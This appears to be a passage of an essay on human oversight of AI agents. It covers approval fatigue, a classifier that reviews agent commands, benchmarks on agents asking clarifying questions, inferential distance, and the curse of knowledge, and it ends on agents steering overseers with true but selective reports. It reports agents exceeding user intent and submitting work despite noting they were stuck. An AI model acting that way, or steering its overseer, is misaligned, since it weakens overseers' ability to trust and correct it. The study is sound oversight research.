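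Mitchell and colleagues add that training can make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate models on what users approve. A tired user readily approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on those approvals produces more such summaries, which make scrutiny harder. This can happen without any intent to deceive, so it could affect an honest agent too.

The evidence for lasting decline is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. It includes developers' own accounts, research on skill loss under other kinds of automation, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The argument also applies more to experts than to laypeople. The city manager has no knowledge of chemistry to lose, but the engineers the manager might consult do.

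One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user a document to evaluate, while the user of an agent has to authorise one step of a plan that is already running, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Many Claude Code users did adapt in a sense, by turning authorisation requests off.

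Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but reject the objection that these would solve the problem, because reading them takes the same attention that is running out and explanations can lead people to trust wrong answers. They also respond to those who expect oversight to become unnecessary once AI systems are well aligned with human values. They reply that such alignment depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences won't achieve it if people prefer whatever sounds fluent and agreeable.

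To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic uses an automated classifier to review most commands. In the experiment with planted commands, it blocked 89% of them. It did less well on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The user knows whether they consented, so asking them is worth the interruption in these cases.

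### Why asking less often is not a simple cure

If too many questions wear people out, the agent could ask only the important ones, but it would have to recognise which those are. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 300 tasks in software engineering and database querying. In each task, annotators introduced three to five gaps by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent couldn't fill the gaps by searching or guessing, but it could ask a simulated human, which replied only to questions that addressed one of them.

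The four models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information from the start, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask for it. The best result was 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks.

Elfeki and colleagues also measured what share of the gaps each model resolved through questions. On database tasks, this ranged from 15% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6, and on software tasks no model reached 50%. The GPT models mostly failed to detect that anything was missing and continued on a wrong assumption. Claude was better at detecting gaps, but it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

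The gap persisted in newer models. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues) tested several of them, this time inside the coding tools that people use. Strong instructions to ask questions raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but the number of questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The best instructions for Claude Code raised its rate only from 3% to 15%. The simulated human who answered the questions never gets tired, but a real person facing nine times as many would probably answer some carelessly, and Codex would lose part of its gain.

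Training may work better than instructions. Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, the model found more of the gaps and asked fewer irrelevant questions. Training on database tasks also helped on software tasks, and vice versa. But the penalty did not grow with the number of questions already asked, although a person finds the fiftieth question of the day more burdensome than the first.

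### Few long reports or many short ones

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention, in which the system must weigh the burden of interrupting someone against the risk of acting alone. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan et al., 2024) gives the example of an email assistant that keeps asking what tone and length to use although the user has already stated a preference. The length of each message matters as well as the number of messages.

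Suppose the city manager has 20 minutes a day for the agent's reports and needs one minute per report to recall what it is about. The rest of the time goes on reading at 240 words per minute:

| Reports per day | Words in total | Words per report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 720 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 240 |
| 15 | 1,200 | 80 |

With 20 reports a day, the manager would have no time left to read any of them.

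Long reports also let the overseer see related choices together. If the agent asked about chloramine on Monday, a pipe study on Wednesday and orthophosphate on Friday, the manager might approve the first and reject the other two to save money, without realising that the first is safe only with the other two. But a manager who approves a long report also approves whatever is on the last page, which they may have skimmed. Short reports make it clearer what the manager is agreeing to, and the agent can send one before each step.

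Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes for review at once. This suits work that is easy to undo. The switch to chloramine is hard to undo, so the manager needs one report on all three decisions before the switch happens. The agent could leave routine adjustments for a monthly summary, but it may misjudge which adjustments are routine. Washington's higher chlorine dose in the 1990s, for example, turned out to matter for the later switch.

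## Inferential distance

A city manager with unlimited time could still fail to follow the agent's report. Someone who has never heard of oxidation can read and remember every sentence about lead scale and still not see why a weaker disinfectant would put lead in the water. The obstacle is inferential distance, the number of ideas a listener must still learn before they can follow a conclusion.

### Why people expect one step

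The idea comes from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). Yudkowsky argues that people expect whatever they want to explain to be one step away from what the listener knows, because for most of human history it was. Hunter-gatherers lived in bands of at most 200 people and had no writing, so everyone in a band shared background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis is or why people drink water. Conclusions in modern science may be a hundred steps from anything a layperson knows, but people still explain and listen as if one step were enough.

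In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a biologist tells a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation of the evidence. The physicist accepts this as a strong argument, because the history of physics has taught physicists to value simplicity. A listener without that background finds the remark mildly interesting and wonders why the biologist is so sure of it. The biologist then thinks the listener is stupid, and the listener thinks the biologist is arrogant. An agent that insists on an expensive pipe study because of "oxidation-reduction potential" could seem arrogant to the manager in the same way.

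The evolutionary part of the argument is speculation. Yudkowsky gives no evidence about how foragers explained things to each other, and a skilled tracker or healer may well have been several steps ahead of the rest of the band. People could also pick up the expectation from everyday conversation, most of which needs only one step. The claim that scientists start too far ahead of their audience rests on Yudkowsky's own observation, though psychologists study a similar failing, called the curse of knowledge, in experiments. Yudkowsky's practical advice, to start an argument from what the audience already knows or accepts, doesn't depend on the story about foragers.

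### Counting the missing ideas

To make the distance exact, picture knowledge as a graph in which each node is an idea. An arrow from idea A to idea B means that a person needs A in order to follow B. For a conclusion $t$, let $A(t)$ be all the ideas from which arrows lead to $t$, directly or through other ideas, and let $K$ be the set of ideas the listener already has. The distance is the number of ideas in $A(t)$ that are missing from $K$:

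$$d(t \mid K) = |A(t) \setminus K|$$

In the water example, the manager knows that chloramine will replace chlorine. The conclusion is that lead may enter the water. Eight ideas connect them:

| | Idea | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead pipes join some houses to the water main | – |
| 2 | A mineral crust, or scale, lines these pipes and contains lead | 1 |
| 3 | Water can oxidise a metal, which means taking electrons from it | – |
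| 4 | Oxidation-reduction potential measures how strongly water does this | 3 |
| 5 | Oxidised lead comes in two forms, Pb(II) and Pb(IV) | 3 |
| 6 | Pb(IV) scale barely dissolves, and Pb(II) scale dissolves more easily | 2, 5 |
| 7 | Strong chlorine keeps the potential high, which keeps the scale in the Pb(IV) form | 2, 4, 5 |
| 8 | Chloramine lowers the potential, so the scale shifts towards Pb(II) | 4, 7 |

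The conclusion follows from ideas 6 and 8. A manager who knows none of the eight ideas is at a distance of 8. A chemist from another city, who knows ideas 3, 4 and 5 but nothing about water pipes, is at a distance of 5. A plumber who knows about the pipes and their scale is at a distance of 6. The same report can't suit all three, because the chemist needs to hear about pipes and the plumber needs to hear about oxidation.

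In 2000, even the professionals were probably missing idea 7, because the federal lead rule assumed that Pb(II) scale was dominant.

The count depends on how finely one divides the ideas. Someone who doesn't know what an electron is needs more than one step to reach idea 3. The count also depends on the route. There is often a shorter one, and the right choice depends on what the overseer has to do with the conclusion. The agent could write that chlorine has kept a protective crust on the city's lead pipes and that chloramine may dissolve it. That takes about two new ide, and it is enough for a manager who only has to decide whether to worry. But a manager who knows only this much cannot tell whether a change in pH would help, or why the tap water tested well for years.

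The formula also leaves out wrong ideas that the listener already holds. The manager has heard that chloramine forms fewer by-products because it is less reactive, and could naturally infer that it is gentler on the pipes too. The agent's main argument for the switch therefore makes the danger harder to believe, and the report has to correct the false inference as well as supply the missing ideas.

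### Eight steps at 90 percent

Suppose the manager grasps each of the eight ideas with a probability of 0.9. If the eight are independent, the manager grasps the whole chain with a probability of

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

A report whose every step is clear to nine readers in ten would then lose more than half of its readers. The short route, with two ideas, would keep 81% of them. For nine in ten to reach the end of the longer report, each step would have to be clear to about 98.7% of readers.

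Independence is a poor assumption here, because the same person reads all eight ideas. Suppose 80% of managers have a 0.98 chance of grasping each idea, and the other 20%, who are tired or have forgotten their school chemistry, have a 0.58 chance. The average chance per idea is still 0.9, but the share of managers who grasp all eight rises to 68%, because the failures fall mostly on the same people. The ideas also build on each other, so a manager who misses idea 3 will probably miss 4 and 5 as well.

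Dependence can also reduce the share of readers who grasp all eight ideas. If the effort of holding one idea in mind pushes out another, failures spread across more readers. With a 90% success rate for each idea, the share who grasp all eight can be anywhere from 20%, if no reader misses more than one idea, to 90%, if the same readers miss all eight. The 43% figure is exactly right, without assuming independence, if 90% is the probability of grasping each idea given that the reader has grasped all the earlier ones.

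A conversation works better than a text. If the agent can detect each idea that the manager has missed and explain it again, and the second attempt also works nine times in ten, the success rate is 99% per idea and 92% for the chain. This takes more of the manager's time, and it works only if the agent can tell when the manager is nodding without having understood.

### Agreeing on a number

A family of mathematical results seems to show that inferential distance should not matter much. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two honest and perfectly rational people cannot "agree to disagree" if they start with the same prior, which is the set of probabilities a person assigns before seeing any evidence. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal. This holds even if neither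 person knows what evidence the other has seen.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), asked how long two such people would have to talk. In the standard procedure, Alice announces her estimate, Bob updates his own and announces it, Alice updates hers, and they continue in this way. To agree to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need a number of messages of the order of

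$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If both ε and δ are 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. That is a lot for a busy manager, but the bound doesn't grow with how much either side knows. Aaronson had instead expected that honest people fail to agree because a full exchange would take too long.

Two people can agree on a probability without sharing the information that would settle the question. In the File Deletion Game, the overseer knows only the version number and the agent knows only the type of code, so each puts the chance that the code will work at 50%. They tell each other this and learn nothing, because each would have said 50% whatever they had seen. If the agent had said "this is legacy code", that would have settled the question. Aaronson treats whether the agreed estimate matches reality as irrelevant to the analysis, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*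 (2024) lists the conditions under which the estimate is approximately correct as an open question.

The theorem also assumes that there is no inferential distance. A perfectly rational person with a full prior already has a probability for every possible state of the world, including those in which lead scale changes form. Such a person can lack facts but not the ideas needed to interpret them. They know what each piece of evidence would imply and what the other person would say in each state. A real manager may know that the city dug up its last lead pipe years ago and never mention it, because they lack the ideas that connect that fact to the disinfectant.

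If the agent says that the risk is 30% and the manager believes it, they agree after one message. But the manager is relying on the agent's judgment, and can't notice a mistake in its reasoning or work out whether orthophosphate would lower the figure. A manager who understood the reasoning would know what the 30% depends on and could see when it should change.

### When the priors differ

People and AI systems don't obviously start with the same prior. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption and calculates how much communication agreement then requires. The model has $N$ participants, some human and some AI, who must agree on $M$ questions. For each question the world can be in at least $D$ different states, and ν measures how far apart the participants' priors are, with zero meaning that they share one. For a broad class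 of conversations, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case is at least of the order of

$$M N^2\,\big[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big]$$

In this class, the participants first build a common prior and then reason from it, and no single bit changes anyone's odds by more than a fixed factor. Sharing a prior removes the term $D\nu$, so the bound no longer depends on the size of the problem. That term can dominate when priors differ. For example, eight yes-or-no facts about a city's pipes give 256 possible states and 20 give more than a million, so if ν is 0.1, $D\nu$ rises from about 26 to about 105,000.

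The bound applies to some hard cases, not to every decision. For conversations of any kind, Nayebi proves only a weaker bound, on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which doesn't depend on $D$. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) is more encouraging because it gives efficient procedures for reaching agreement that require neither a common prior nor perfect rationality.

Real participants also have limited computing power. One of Nayebi's guarantees covers two such participants who share a prior and need to agree only very roughly on a single question. The number of basic operations it allows for has about 19 trillion digits. One particular method might need that many, but a better method could need far fewer. Nayebi also proves that methods based on random sampling can be slow when the priors differ only about something very rare. A difference of one part in a million can require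 around a million samples before the first message. An overseer's answer matters most in rare disasters, so Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on situations where safety is at stake.

Even this model gives every participant a probability for every state. Different priors are therefore a milder problem than missing ideas, and the participants' agreement is still about a number.

### What four grandmasters learned

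Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used chess to test whether a machine can pass on its ideas as well as its estimates. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any human.

The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes as it evaluates a position. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered, and searched for a simple pattern that was stronger in the preferred line at every move. Each pattern of this kind was a candidate concept. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

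- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

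The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved about four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the solutions consisted only of moves.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
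| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 51** |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which made White's later queen sacrifice work. Grandmasters know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but this combination was new to the one who tried the puzzle. On new puzzles with the same concept, that grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

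The study had four participants and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues themselves call it a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier for some concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, though players at that level already do this. The heavy filtering of candidate concepts makes it hard to extend the result to everything AlphaZero has learned, although many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar or useless rather than too difficult.

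The grandmasters were also about as close to AlphaZero in chess knowledge as any human can be. They had nearly all the prerequisites, so each concept may have been only a step or two away, yet they still missed more than half of the final puzzles. An overseer who lacks eight ideas would be much worse off. Even when the grandmasters learned to find the moves, they could not necessarily explain why the moves worked. The researchers tried to describe some of the concepts in words but warned that the descriptions might be incomplete.

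In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately they could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from each layer of a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to 50–65% in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. The deeper layers may still contain the human concepts in a form the test missed. If they don't, explaining the network's reasons truthfully would require ideas that chess players have no words for.

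### Whether some ideas are out of reach

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there are no ideas people couldn't learn. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a human can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. A brain has limited speed and memory, but people already extend both with writing and computers. On this view, people can reach every node in the graph, and a superhuman agent is only further along.

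The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in a 1989 paper on consciousness. He argued that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to an idea, meaning that its ways of forming concepts can never produce that idea. A monkey will not grasp what an electron is, no matter how patiently someone teaches it. Human minds also evolved, so they probably have limits too. If so, the graph contains nodes that no explanation can help a human understand.

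Deutsch's side can reply that monkeys lack a language in which they can build new concepts without limit. Once a species has one, there may be no further barrier of the same kind. McGinn's side also has difficulty giving an example of an idea that is closed to humans, because anyone who could describe it fully would have grasped it.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as understanding. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every calculation in AlphaZero's network by hand, arrive at its move, and might still have no idea why the move was good. So although people with paper can carry out any computation, it doesn't follow that they can understand everything. Deutsch would say that an explanation is more than a list of calculations, and that once somebody found an explanation for the move, people could learn it. But some moves may be good only because of thousands of small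 considerations that no shorter account can replace. The grandmasters' results don't settle the dispute, since both views are consistent with experts learning some new ideas from a machine.

The time that Deutsch's view requires is already a serious limit for an overseer who has to make a decision. If each new idea takes 15 minutes to teach, the eight ideas about lead take two hours. A conclusion a hundred ideas away takes 25 hours, and one a thousand ideas away takes more than six working weeks. An overseer can sometimes accept a conclusion without learning the ideas that lead to it, as when a computer has checked a mathematical proof, but few decisions about a city's water have such a proof.

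### Teaching the overseer or forgetting

An agent could start to reduce the inferential distance long before it needs an answer from its overseer. The AI safety researcher Max Harms describes this in "Cognitive Legibility", a very short story about Cora, an agent built to keep her human principal, Prince, able to correct her. Cora keeps a journal of her thoughts that Prince can read, with explanations marked off from the thoughts. Whenever a line of thought needs a lot of explanation, she takes this as a sign that her view of the world is drifting away from his.

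Cora notices that her thinking about biology and medicine has become too complex for Prince, and warns him that he may no longer be able to correct her mistakes. She suggests teaching him some basic biology, writing a book about her current views, and forgetting some of her more unusual beliefs in favour of mainstream ones. She changes her thinking only after he agrees.

Harms wrote the stories to show how such an agent should behave, not how to build one. But the length of the explanation is a practical measure of distance, and an agent could track it without knowing exactly which ideas the listener lacks. Early teaching also makes sense for the city manager, who could learn about oxidation over a month instead of on the day of the decision. Yudkowsky advises never hinting that the audience lacks background knowledge, because people find it condescending. Cora's openness goes against this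 advice, but an overseer whose job is to correct the agent may take such a hint better than a stranger in an argument would.

Forgetting shortens the distance by removing the agent's conclusions that the overseer can't follow. Prince has to decide which beliefs Cora should give up, although he doesn't understand them well enough to know which are true. In Washington in 2000, the belief that chlorine was holding the lead in place would have been unusual, and it would have conflicted with the assumption behind the federal rule. An agent that had forgotten it could have written a short, clear and honest report in favour of chloramine, which the manager would have fully understood.

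## The curse of knowledge

An agent that wants to shorten the inferential distance has to estimate it first, and people tend to underestimate it. The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others know or will understand. A chemist who learned about oxidation decades ago easily forgets that the word means nothing to a city manager. The error persists even when people have money at stake or are warned about it. Some evidence suggests that AI systems misjudge people too.

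### Guessing what others would guess

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, took the term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth and gave it a formula. Let $E_0$ be the forecast of someone with little information and $E_1$ the forecast of someone who has the same information and more. When the better-informed person guesses what the other will forecast, the guess is

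$$G = w\,E_1 + (1 - w)\,E_0$$

The right guess is $E_0$, so $w$ should be zero. If $w$ is 1, the informed person assumes that everybody knows what they know.

Suppose the city manager puts the chance of lead contamination at 5% and the agent puts it at 45%. With a $w$ of 0.5, the agent guesses that the manager puts it at 25%. The manager would order a pipe study at anything above 20%, so the agent sees no need to add a warning. The manager, whose estimate is really 5%, then approves the switch without the study, even though the agent has been honest throughout.

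To measure $w$, Camerer and colleagues had 51 students at the Wharton business school read investment reports on eight real companies and predict each company's earnings for 1980. Two months later, two groups of nine other students read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in. They traded an asset that paid out the average prediction of the 51 students, so a trader who let the actual earnings influence the price stood to lose money.

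Prices still settled between the first group's prediction and the actual earnings. Another 32 students, at the University of Chicago, made the same guesses alone, for a dollar each time they came within 10%. Their bias was about twice that of the traders. Telling 13 of them the right answer after every guess made no difference. But 31 Chicago students who had not seen the actual earnings guessed the first group's predictions without any systematic error, so people can evidently judge what others will think when they don't know more than the others do.

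One of the companies shows how this might happen. Its earnings per share rose from $3.37 in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980, and the report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. This remark looks like an obvious clue that earnings would recover by that amount if you know the outcome, but to everyone else it is one detail among many. Likewise, an agent that knows about lead scale could think a passing mention of the city's old pipes is a sufficient hint.

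### Songs, telephones and algebra

The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's unpublished 1990 dissertation, in which some participants tapped the rhythms of famous songs for others to name. The tappers expected listeners to recognise half of the songs, but listeners recognised only 2.5% of 120, according to The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge*. The tappers were imagining a melody that the listeners couldn't hear. Tapping removes nearly everything that identifies a tune, so the study is better evidence that people overestimate what others will understand than of how much they usually do.

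Written messages have a similar problem. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a 2005 study in which people emailed a joke and overestimated how funny the recipients would find it. Their overestimates were larger if they had just watched a video of someone performing the joke.

In a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds, people with varying amounts of experience predicted how long beginners would need to learn tasks on a mobile phone, including voicemail. The most experienced people underestimated the time the most, according to OpenSesame, a company that sells online training.

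Teachers can also misjudge what their students know, even though judging it is part of their job. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which 105 teachers ranked six types of mathematics problem by how hard their students would find them. Some problems were stories, some were equations in words ("double a number, add 6 and you get 20"), and some were equations in symbols. High school teachers expected symbols to be easier than words. But Koedinger (2012) presented figures showing that algebra students solved 70% of the story problems, 61% of the word equations and 42% of the symbolic ones.

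The study compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the students' results was 0.733 for middle school teachers and exactly 0 for high school teachers, who had studied more mathematics.

Another possible reason is that high school teachers believed their textbooks. *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000) found that the predictions closely matched the order of topics in textbooks, and Koedinger and Nathan (2004) cite an analysis in which nine of ten textbooks introduced new topics with symbols before stories. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, a study of 48 people, found that those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to see equations as a necessary step before story problems, whether or not they planned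 to teach. That fits the curse of knowledge, but it also fits the textbook explanation, because people who have studied more mathematics have read more textbooks.

### Why knowing gets in the way

Later experiments have reproduced the general effect many times. In one, described in the review *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, children and adults saw a picture before a cover hid most of it, then overestimated how many people could identify it from the visible part. Specific figures are less certain. The estimate that a market halves the bias, for instance, rests on two sessions with nine traders each.

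Researchers disagree about what causes the curse of knowledge. Some think people start from their own view and fail to adjust it enough. Others think people misread fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind, as a sign that it is common knowledge. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* cites two experiments in which children learned the answers to factual questions and estimated how many of their peers would know them. The children overestimated only when the answers were familiar to them. If they had merely failed to set their new knowledge aside, unfamiliar answers should have had the same effect.

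Practice may also contribute to the curse of knowledge. Nathan and colleagues point to research in which experts and novices think aloud as they work. Novices take deliberate steps that they can report afterwards, but experts perform many steps automatically and remember little of them. This would explain why experts leave steps out of an explanation without noticing. A language model that reasons in writing has a record of many of its steps, but the record doesn't show which ones a layperson would find hard.

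*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) tested whether people rely too much on their own experience. In the first of four experiments, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, learned the correct answers and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one. They did this three times with the same questions, and their estimates became less accurate each time, both on average and in distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

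Participants relied less on their own experience as they learned. They gave it too much weight at the start, but not by the end. Tullis and Feder argue that learning destroys useful evidence. Someone who struggles with a question has a clue that others will struggle too, but once they know all the answers, every question feels easy. In a later experiment, making people rely less on their own knowledge did not improve their estimates.

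How to correct an agent depends on what causes the curse of knowledge. If the agent only gave its own view too much weight, it could lower its estimate of how much the overseer understands by a fixed amount. But if it has no evidence about what the overseer finds hard, it can't tell what to change, and someone has to give it data about real readers.

### Whether language models misjudge people too

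In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 language models rate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from four exams: the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They compared these ratings with difficulty levels derived from real students' answers, again by correlating the two rankings. The correlation averaged 0.28 across models and exams. It was highest for SAT mathematics, at 0.41, and lowest for the medical exam, at 0.13.

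The models also took the exams themselves:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 43% | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 |

Li and colleagues call their explanation the curse of knowledge. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models could solve 70% of the questions that students found hardest. The models' difficulty ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale and agreed with each other more than with the students' results.

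The table only partly supports this explanation. The models that knew least were the worst judges of difficulty, the opposite of what the curse of knowledge predicts. Knowledge seems to help only up to a point. Among the nine models that answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, the correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 with no clear trend. Li and colleagues also showed the models the correct answer before asking for a rating. Seeing the answer is enough to produce the bias in people, and the study did not test how models rate difficulty without seeing it.

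Telling the models to imagine a weaker student had little effect. GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the medical questions correctly with no assigned role and 93.9% when playing a student with limited mastery of the subject. Averaging its difficulty ratings across several such roles raised its correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out.

The models were not much better at judging their own limits. On average, they rated a question they had answered wrongly as harder than one they had answered correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5 did so 67% of the time.

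The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so current models may do better. Li and colleagues neither showed the models examples of real students' mistakes nor trained them on such mistakes, and they say that either might help. But a decision report is harder than an exam question, because the agent must judge which ideas this particular overseer lacks and which wrong ones they hold. Science Media Centre Spain, in *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, reports on a November 2025 study that put 13,000 questions to 24 models. The newest models were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but had difficulty when a user introduced a false statement with "I believe that". The manager who thinks chloramine is gentler on pipes holds a false belief of this kind.

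### Readers who think they have understood

An overseer could correct an agent's misjudgment by saying "I don't follow", but may not realize they need to, because readers overestimate their own understanding too. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiments, in which people rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell as they went along.

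The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, and can feel fully informed without knowing about radio waves. The city manager knows how to approve a change of disinfectant and what it costs, and could mistake this for understanding the change.

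An international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, found a similar gap outside the laboratory. More than 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% could pick the correct explanation from the options given.

Explanations can make the problem worse. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people a language model's answers to questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the answers. The researchers chose questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, and the three models tested answered 50%, 55% and 63% of them correctly.

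People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more accurate. Each model's answer was fixed before it wrote the explanation, so the extra text could have helped only by letting people tell right answers from wrong ones.

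As a remedy, Steyvers and colleagues tested matching the explanation's wording to the model's confidence, measured from the probability it assigned to its answer. When the explanation sounded unsure where the model was unsure, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the announcement of the published paper, the lead author described "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025).

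This is a problem for an agent that tries to close an inferential distance by writing more. If the agent carefully explains eight ideas about lead scale, the manager might understand only three but feel as confident as if they had understood all eight. The agent would then see no sign that anything was missing.

### What helps

Imagining the reader is the easiest remedy to try, but it has the weakest record. Tullis and Feder list studies in which warnings about the bias, instructions to take the other person's perspective, and rewards for accuracy all failed to reduce it. Hinds asked experts to recall how long they had taken to learn the task themselves, and gave them a list of problems that beginners run into, but neither improved their predictions. The language models that played weak students failed in the same way.

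Asking the reader questions works better if the questions require more than a yes. Readers asked "Is that clear?" are likely to overrate their understanding, as people did before they tried to explain a zipper. Asking them to explain the matter in their own words, which doctors call teach-back, reveals gaps in their understanding to both them and the writer. The agent could ask the manager what would happen to the pipes if the city switched without adding orthophosphate. Rozenblit and Keil's evidence suggests that such questions lower unjustified confidence, but not that the reader then learns what was missing. Every question also takes up some of the overseer's limited attention.

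Data about real readers has better support. *Predicting the unpredictable* (Foster and Stannard, 2026) describes seven mathematics teachers who predicted what percentage of students would choose each of four answers to a question, then saw the actual percentages. Each wrong answer corresponded to a particular misconception. Across a total of 37 sessions, each lasting 20 to 30 minutes, all seven teachers became more accurate, mostly in the first three sessions.

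That seems to conflict with Camerer and colleagues' finding that participants gained nothing from feedback. The two kinds of feedback may explain the difference. Learning the average forecast for one company's earnings told a student little about the next company, whereas a teacher who discovers that many students add the denominators of two fractions can use this on every later question about fractions. Seven teachers is a small group, but an agent could keep the same kind of record of which passages in its past reports people misread and what they took them to mean.

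A new report can still confuse readers in a new way, so it helps to test the text on an uninformed reader first. The best argument for this is that the Chicago students who hadn't seen the earnings judged other uninformed people without bias. A few readers are enough to find large problems. If a passage misleads 30% of people, there is an 83% chance ($1 - 0.7^5$) that it will mislead at least one of five test readers. If it misleads 10%, the chance is only 41%, and the agent would need 22 readers to raise it to 90%.

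Li and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker language model would be a poor sample reader. When they ranked the exam questions by how many models got them wrong, the order correlated with human difficulty at only 0.13 to 0.39. Using a human reader takes longer, but that matters less for a decision about drinking water than for one due in a minute. The manager's office probably has suitable readers. A clerk in the finance department knows about as little water chemistry as the manager, and could read the draft and say whether it would be safe to approve the switch and postpone the pipe study.

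## How a true summary steers the answer

Steering is influence on the overseer's answer that comes from choosing what to say and how to say it, even when all of it is true. An agent that tests its drafts on a clerk learns which passages confuse people and also which drafts get approved. Once it can predict the overseer's answer to each honest report it might write, choosing a report also means choosing the answer.

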